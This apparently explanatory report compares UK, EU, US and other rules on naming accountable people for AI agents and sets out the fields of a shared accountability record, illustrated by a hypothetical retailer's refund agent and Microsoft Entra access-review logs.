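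The UK government comes closer to requiring a single named person for its own projects. A senior responsible owner is the official accountable for whether a project or programme meets its objectives. For the largest projects, the government publishes the owner's appointment letter, and a parliamentary committee can question the owner directly. Under government project guidance, one person holds the post, supported by a project director and a board. If a department appointed two officials in a job share, the most sensible reading is that each would be accountable for the whole project, because the post is meant to stop officials from telling a committee that somebody else was in charge.

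The government's standard for publishing information about its algorithmic tools also has a field for the role title of the senior responsible owner. The public can learn which post is accountable for a tool without learning who holds it. The owner is accountable to the department and Parliament, and a citizen harmed by the tool would normally bring a claim against the department.

### When several executives are guilty of one violation

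Under American food and drug law, courts can convict a manager who neither took part in a violation nor knew about it. This rule, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, comes from two Supreme Court cases.

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers, repackaged them and sold them under its own label. The government prosecuted him and the company for shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on a verdict for the company. In 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It held that everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction commits the offence, and left juries to decide who had such a share. The dissenters objected that Congress had not clearly made individual officers liable.

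John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. When the government wrote to Park about Baltimore, his staff told him that the local vice president was dealing with it. Park testified that he could have done nothing more constructive. There were still rodents in the Baltimore warehouse in March 1972. Acme pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Park, who was fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975.

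The court required prosecutors to show not just that Park was president, but that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. An officer can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Delegating the work did not clear Park, partly because the earlier problem in Philadelphia had shown that he could not rely on his system of delegation.

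Under this test, several people can be guilty of the same violation. In 2010 eggs from an Iowa company caused an outbreak of salmonella. The company's owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer, both pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. A court sentenced each of them to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

The doctrine mostly applies to laws that protect public health and safety, so it would not cover wrong refunds. Its test of authority is still relevant to agents. Someone listed as a sponsor who could not change, stop or correct the agent would have a good argument that they were powerless. Under Microsoft's rules, both Maya and Tom can disable the refund agent, so neither could make that argument.

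### California's rule against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. Air Canada's attempt to separate itself from its chatbot would also fail under this rule.

AB 316 does not require a company to name anyone. It also does not create a new right to sue, so the claimant still has to prove a case under existing law. Defendants can dispute what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it, and can present evidence that other people or companies were at fault. The retailer could argue that its supplier's update was to blame, but it could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

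In California, shared fault can reduce what a defendant owes, depending on the type of loss. Each defendant found at fault is generally liable for all economic losses, such as medical costs, but pays for non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering, only in proportion to its own fault. If the retailer were 30% at fault for $100,000 of each type, it could have to pay up to $130,000, and could then seek a contribution from the others at fault towards the economic part.

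### A federal bill on hacking by agents

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill addresses agents that break into computers, a narrower problem than its title suggests. Existing anti-hacking law generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

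MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill with separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing these offences.

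Both could therefore be liable for one attack, and neither could avoid liability by citing the other's failure. But for companies where several people own an agent, the bill leaves unclear whether the "operator" is the retailer, the employee who started the agent, or both. Murphy said that the bill would make the heads of large AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time", so he at least expects it to apply to individuals. Ordinary co-sponsors of an agent would want to know whether approving it counts as knowingly running it.

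It is also unclear whose recklessness matters. In MeriTalk's summary of the operator's test, it is the agent that recklessly causes damage, but an agent has no state of mind for a court to examine. Hawley himself says, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". That version makes more sense, because a court could ask what warnings Maya and Tom each had before they let the agent run.

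The bill had not become law when the law firm Dickinson Wright published *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) on 9 November. The firm says no federal statute specifically covers liability for AI agents. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections, but that their AI policy is not yet clear. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, so even a bill with support from both parties could face a veto.

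Claimants are already suing before Congress acts. Dickinson Wright describes a suit by Florida's attorney general against both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The suit does not show that Altman is liable, but it does show that a company's size and long chain of command may not protect its leaders from being sued.

### Contracts that move the loss to the customer

Some AI suppliers are trying to reduce their liability, although legislators are considering increasing it. According to Dickinson Wright, one large provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. If the retailer had accepted such a term and the supplier's Friday update caused the wrong refunds, the retailer might have no claim against the supplier, even though only the supplier could have prevented them.

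The term has less effect on outsiders. A shopper who never agreed to it can still bring any claim the law allows against the supplier, and a regulator can still enforce the supplier's own duties. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against a supplier of hiring software, on the theory that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent. The retailer also cannot use its contract with the supplier to refuse a customer's valid claim.

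A contract can also give the customer more control, which may be more useful than a promise of compensation. Mondaq reports that the FCA wants financial firms to consider negotiating notice of changes to a supplier's model. With a week's notice, Priya could have tested Friday's update, and with a right to refuse it, she could have kept the old model over the weekend. Without either, the retailer would pay for decisions that none of its four named people could influence.

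The table sets these rules side by side. "Exposure" means the legal or official consequences a person or organisation could face.

| Rule or framework | Who must be named or assigned | Is sharing allowed? | Does sharing reduce exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime | Senior managers, with written responsibilities | Yes, if the firm can justify it | No, but the regulator judges each person's steps separately |
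| Australia's accountability regime | Registered accountable persons | Yes | No, each owes the duties |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2), not yet in force | Competent people to oversee a high-risk system | Yes | No, the deployer remains liable |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5), not yet in force | At least two people to confirm an identification | Required, with exceptions | No |
| GDPR, Article 26 | The organisations that are joint controllers | Yes | Not against the injured person, though one controller can recover from another |
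| Singapore's agentic AI framework | People or teams for each duty, voluntarily | Yes | It has no direct legal effect |
| UK senior responsible owner | One official | Not normally | No, on the most sensible reading of a job share |
| US responsible corporate officer doctrine | Nobody in advance | Several people can be guilty | No, unless an officer was powerless |
| California's AB 316 | Nobody | Several defendants can be liable | Sometimes, because others' fault can reduce a share |
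| AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill | No naming duty in its announced terms | Operators and developers could both be liable | Probably not, since each faces its own test |

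## What should a report on shared accountability record?

Under several of these rules, each person's conduct is judged separately, so anyone investigating the wrong refunds will need to know what Maya, Tom, Priya and Luis had each agreed to do and what each decided. The retailer could keep that information in a shared accountability report, a record of who is accountable for what on one agent. A search found no standard document with that name.

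The closest matches divide duties between organisations or parts of a system. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) divides responsibility into layers, such as how a business uses a system, who owns its data and who provides its model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* builds on a scheme that distributes 247 control objectives among five roles, from the cloud provider to the customer. Either could help the retailer work out what to expect from its suppliers, but in the Alliance's scheme all four colleagues would probably fall under "customer".

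### Records that already do part of the job

UK financial regulation has the most useful model. *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime*, a chapter of the FCA's handbook, requires banks and many other firms to keep an up-to-date management responsibilities map. The map names a firm's senior people and describes what each is responsible for.

The map must clearly show how people share or divide responsibilities. If a firm assigns an FCA-prescribed responsibility to two people, it must record its reasons, and the FCA also expects details of how they will carry out the work. The firm should use a checklist to confirm that each prescribed responsibility has a holder or to explain why it doesn't.

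By that standard, the retailer would have to list Maya and Tom as sponsors and also record whether both answer for payment losses, why it chose that arrangement and how they divide the checking. But these maps describe people's jobs, so even a complete and accurate one might not record who approved a particular change to an agent.

The UK government's public records of its algorithmic tools contain less about people. Guidance on the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) says the senior responsible owner should ideally answer for a tool's use in practice, not only its technical delivery. Public bodies also publish a team email address, which stays current when an individual leaves. The field list in *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021) allows a record to have several suppliers but only one owner. The government has since updated the template, though its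 guidance still refers to a single owner. Two officials sharing the role would have no dedicated field for explaining the arrangement.

These records give only the owner's job title, which is reasonable for public records, but the retailer's internal report also needs to name the person who held that job on the day something went wrong.

Agent inventories, which list an organisation's agents, are more useful in an emergency. IF4IT's *AI Agents Inventory and Attributes*, a template from a foundation that publishes IT guidance, has fields for the business owner, the technical owner, one accountable individual, the person with stop authority and the escalation path. Only the field for subject experts explicitly accepts several entries, so there is no obvious place to list Tom as co-sponsor. Somebody also has to fill in the fields by hand and keep checking them, or they will go out of date.

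Rencore's scans of Entra avoid that work, but a count of sponsors with working accounts does not show what those sponsors have agreed to do.

The access-review history report that administrators can download from Microsoft Entra records the reviewer's name, answer and reason, the date, the system's recommendation and who applied the result. It also marks items that nobody reviewed. It does not record which of two sponsors has the final say, or who takes over when one leaves.

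A "Don't know" answer may be hard to find in that history. Microsoft lists it as a separate value in individual decision records, but its description of the downloadable report mentions only approvals, denials and items not reviewed. The retailer should check how the report shows "Don't know" answers, because a reviewer who was unsure has not approved anything.

### The fields the report needs

The retailer can work out the fields from the questions an investigator would ask:

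- Who answers for each duty? Each duty needs its own row, with the people who hold it, the person they answer to, and whether they hold it alone, jointly or in part. If in part, the row has to say which part.
- Who can stop the agent? Besides a name, this needs the hours the person covers, the account they would use and the date they last tested it.
- Who decides when the sponsors disagree? The report should also give the default that applies until that person decides.
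- Who replaces whom? A deputy for a holiday may not be the right successor after a resignation, so these are separate fields.
- What did each reviewer decide, when, and on what information? This takes the answer, the time, the reason, the exact version of the proposal and the documents the reviewer opened.
- What did nobody review? Each item needs its due date and whatever the system did by default.

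The information behind a decision is the hardest of these to record. Entra's decision records include a reason and the system's recommendation, but they have no field for what the reviewer read. The retailer could attach the proposal and the test results to each approval request and log which files each person opened. Opening a file does not prove that someone read it carefully, but an approver who never opened the test results cannot have relied on them.

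When one accountable person replaces another, the FCA's handover rules are a good guide to what to record. A firm must take all reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information they could reasonably expect to need, including details of possible rule breaches. The FCA wants this material to set priorities and to contain "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures". The departing manager could record it in a handover certificate, although the FCA accepts that this will sometimes be impractical. If Maya leaves and the managing director takes over the refund agent, it would help him more to know that the £2,000 limit still worries her than to have a list of permissions.

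The retailer should also save a dated copy whenever someone's role changes. The FCA treats past versions of a responsibilities map as part of a firm's records, and many insurers must keep each version for ten years after replacing it.

### Linking every change to a person

These fields are reliable only if the retailer's logs link each configuration change and approval to an individual. For access reviews, Entra's link between a decision and an individual seems fairly strong, because Microsoft lets only the listed reviewers update a decision.

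Changes to an agent take more work to trace. Microsoft Entra's audit log has fields for who initiated and performed an action, but an agent can also appear in them, as either a service principal or a user. A separate field, agentType, identifies agents. The value "notAgentic" doesn't establish that a person acted, because ordinary software accounts have the same value.

A report needs more detail when the sponsor is a group. Suppose eight customer service managers sponsor the refund agent as a group, and one of them disables it. The log entry needs to identify her account, since the group's name would fit all eight. The report also needs to list the group's members on that date, because an investigator may want to know who else could have acted. It should name the member responsible for each duty, or each manager can say that a colleague was dealing with the incorrect refunds.

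The refund limit is more likely to be in the agent's own configuration or the payment system than in Entra. Whichever system holds it needs to log who changed the limit, its previous value, and which approvals covered that exact change. A change can't be reliably traced to the person who made it if several engineers share an administrator account or an employee lets an agent work through their own account.

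### What the final answer leaves out

Suppose Maya denies an employee continued access to the payment records on Monday because he has moved to another team, and Tom approves it on Thursday. Entra uses the last answer, so the employee keeps his access, and the decision record contains only Tom's approval. If the employee later leaks the records, Maya will find it harder to show that she objected, and nobody will know to ask Tom why he overruled her.

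Entra's decision records do not appear to keep answers that are overwritten within a single stage of a review. Each record holds only one decision, reviewer, reason and time. Microsoft's *accessReviewDecision resource type (deprecated)*, which documents an older version, states that Entra updates the record when another reviewer overrides the decision. Answers from different stages should be easier to recover, because Microsoft lets administrators list the decisions for each stage.

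The first answer may still be in the audit log, because Microsoft lists approving, denying and resetting a decision as separate activities. A query on KQL Search's *Entra ID* page extracts the reviewer and the user concerned from each approval. An investigator could probably reconstruct the disagreement from these events, but Microsoft does not promise this. The retailer can check by having one reviewer deny access to a test account and another approve it, then looking for both events in the log.

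DataBee's *Tracking Activity with the Audit Trail* describes a product that keeps a chronological list of approvals, denials and reminders, including who made each decision.

The retailer also has to export the review history before it expires. Since 15 August 2025 Microsoft has made only the last 12 months of access-review data available, although it says this does not affect audit logs. Each history report can be downloaded for only 30 days. If a customer's complaint about a leak arrives 14 months after the review, even Tom's final answer may no longer be in the review history.

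Overwritten answers can also help an auditor decide where to look. Under the earlier invented error rates, a reviewer keeps 30% of unneeded permissions and removes 10% of needed ones. Suppose two people independently review 1,000 permissions, of which 200 are unneeded, and the second person's answer always counts. The company keeps 780 permissions, of which 60, or about 8%, are unneeded. The first reviewer had denied 114 of those 780, and 42 of the 114, or about 37%, are unneeded. By rechecking only those 114, which the auditor could not identify from the final answers alone, the auditor could find 70% of the unneeded permissions that the company kept.

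### The refund agent's report before and after

Suppose Priya raised the refund limit on a Wednesday. An alarm reached Luis at 3 a.m. that Sunday, but his account lacked permission to disable the agent. Maya was travelling and did not disable it until midnight. The table shows the retailer's report for the Tuesday before the change and the Monday after the wrong refunds.

| Question | Tuesday, before the change | Monday, after the incident |
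|---|---|---|
| Who answers for refund policy? | Maya, to the managing director | No change |
| Who answers for payment losses? | Blank | Maya and Tom jointly, to the managing director |
| Who answers for settings and credentials? | Priya | Priya, but the managing director must agree to any new limit |
| Who tests the supplier's model updates? | Blank | Priya |
| Who can stop the agent? | Maya, Tom and Priya. Luis is on call at weekends but has no permission | Maya, Tom, Priya and Luis, who became a sponsor today for emergency stops only |
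| Who can restart it? | Priya | Priya, once the managing director agrees |
| Who decides if the sponsors disagree? | Maya | The managing director, until the investigation ends |
| Who replaces whom? | Blank | Tom replaces Maya. The managing director will name a replacement for Priya by Friday |
| What did reviewers decide about the £2,000 limit? | No proposal yet | On Wednesday Maya approved at 10:15, Tom at 11:40 and Luis at 14:05. All three opened Priya's summary, and none opened her test report |
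| What did nobody review? | The access of 3 of the 12 people who can read payment records | The same 3, and the supplier's model update on Friday |

Most of the gaps already existed on Tuesday. If somebody had filled in the report then and noticed that Luis had no permission to stop the agent, he could have stopped it at 3 a.m. on Sunday, before it paid the last 175 wrong refunds. The report would also have shown the approvers that nobody had agreed to answer for payment losses, which each of them might have assumed was a colleague's job. It would not have made anyone open Priya's test results.

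Maya and Tom's joint duty starts on Monday. The retailer must not go back and fill in Tuesday's blank, because that would make it look as though Tom had accepted the duty before the losses.

### Four tests of a useful report

The report should name someone for every duty. Tuesday's report names no one for payment losses or model updates, and the blanks make those gaps easy to spot. A duty missing from the list is harder to notice. The FCA publishes 33 examples of business areas and functions that firms can use as a prompt, but warns that the list is incomplete. The retailer could also go through its past incidents and ask who would answer for each one today.

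The report should also name people only for tasks they have the authority to carry out. Luis lacks that authority on Tuesday, which the retailer could have discovered by asking him to disable a test agent with the account he uses at weekends. Maya can be named for stopping the agent, but not for its settings, because a sponsor cannot change them.

The report must not show an item as approved if nobody reviewed it. The three people in the last row kept their access because no reviewer answered, so the report lists them as unreviewed. In an example from Microsoft, an unreviewed item has the decision "NotReviewed" and no reviewer's name. The retailer should apply the same rule when software approves an item by default, and count an approval only if it can attribute it to a person.

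Finally, the list should not include anyone who has left. Comparing it daily with the directory's disabled accounts would show if Maya had resigned, and comparing job titles or departments would show if she had moved to another team.

The three approvals of the £2,000 limit would pass all four tests. Each came from a current employee with the authority to give it, and none was automatic. Without the note that nobody had opened the test report, an investigator would not learn that the approvals were poor.

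### Does the report just create paperwork?

People may write these reports to protect themselves. Luis might add "relied on engineering's assessment" to everything he approves, and Maya might stop approving anything that carries a risk. Routine records can also become a formality. Microsoft has called access reviews "often a checkbox exercise" in which long lists and too little context lead to rubber-stamping. Microsoft was promoting an AI tool to help reviewers, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but the hospital studies found the same weakness in signed double-checks.

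Some self-protection is useful, however. If Luis writes that he relied on Priya's summary, the next approver knows that Luis has not checked the test results. Recording objections also protects the people who object. If the system keeps only the final answer, Tom can overrule Maya without leaving a trace, so she has little reason to object.

The greater danger is that people will leave out their doubts. If the retailer punishes Luis for admitting that he did not open a file, people will stop admitting such things. The retailer cannot promise to ignore serious neglect, but it can treat an honest entry in a routine review as a reason to fix the process, and it can punish falsified entries much more severely.

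The amount of work depends on how much the retailer includes. The FCA expects that a small, simple firm may need only one sheet of paper for its responsibilities map. Most public bodies take about three to five hours to write an *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* record once they have the information. At four hours each, reports on 40 agents would take 160 hours, or about a month of one person's time, not counting updates.

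Four hours is little time to spend on an agent that can lose up to £16,700 an hour. For an agent that only answers questions about the returns policy, the retailer could record just a sponsor's name and a tested way to switch it off. IF4IT similarly requires a single accountable individual only for agents that deal with outsiders or have more autonomy. For the refund agent, software can copy the names, times and answers from the logs, so Maya and Tom need to write only what the logs don't contain, such as why they share a duty and what their successors should worry about.
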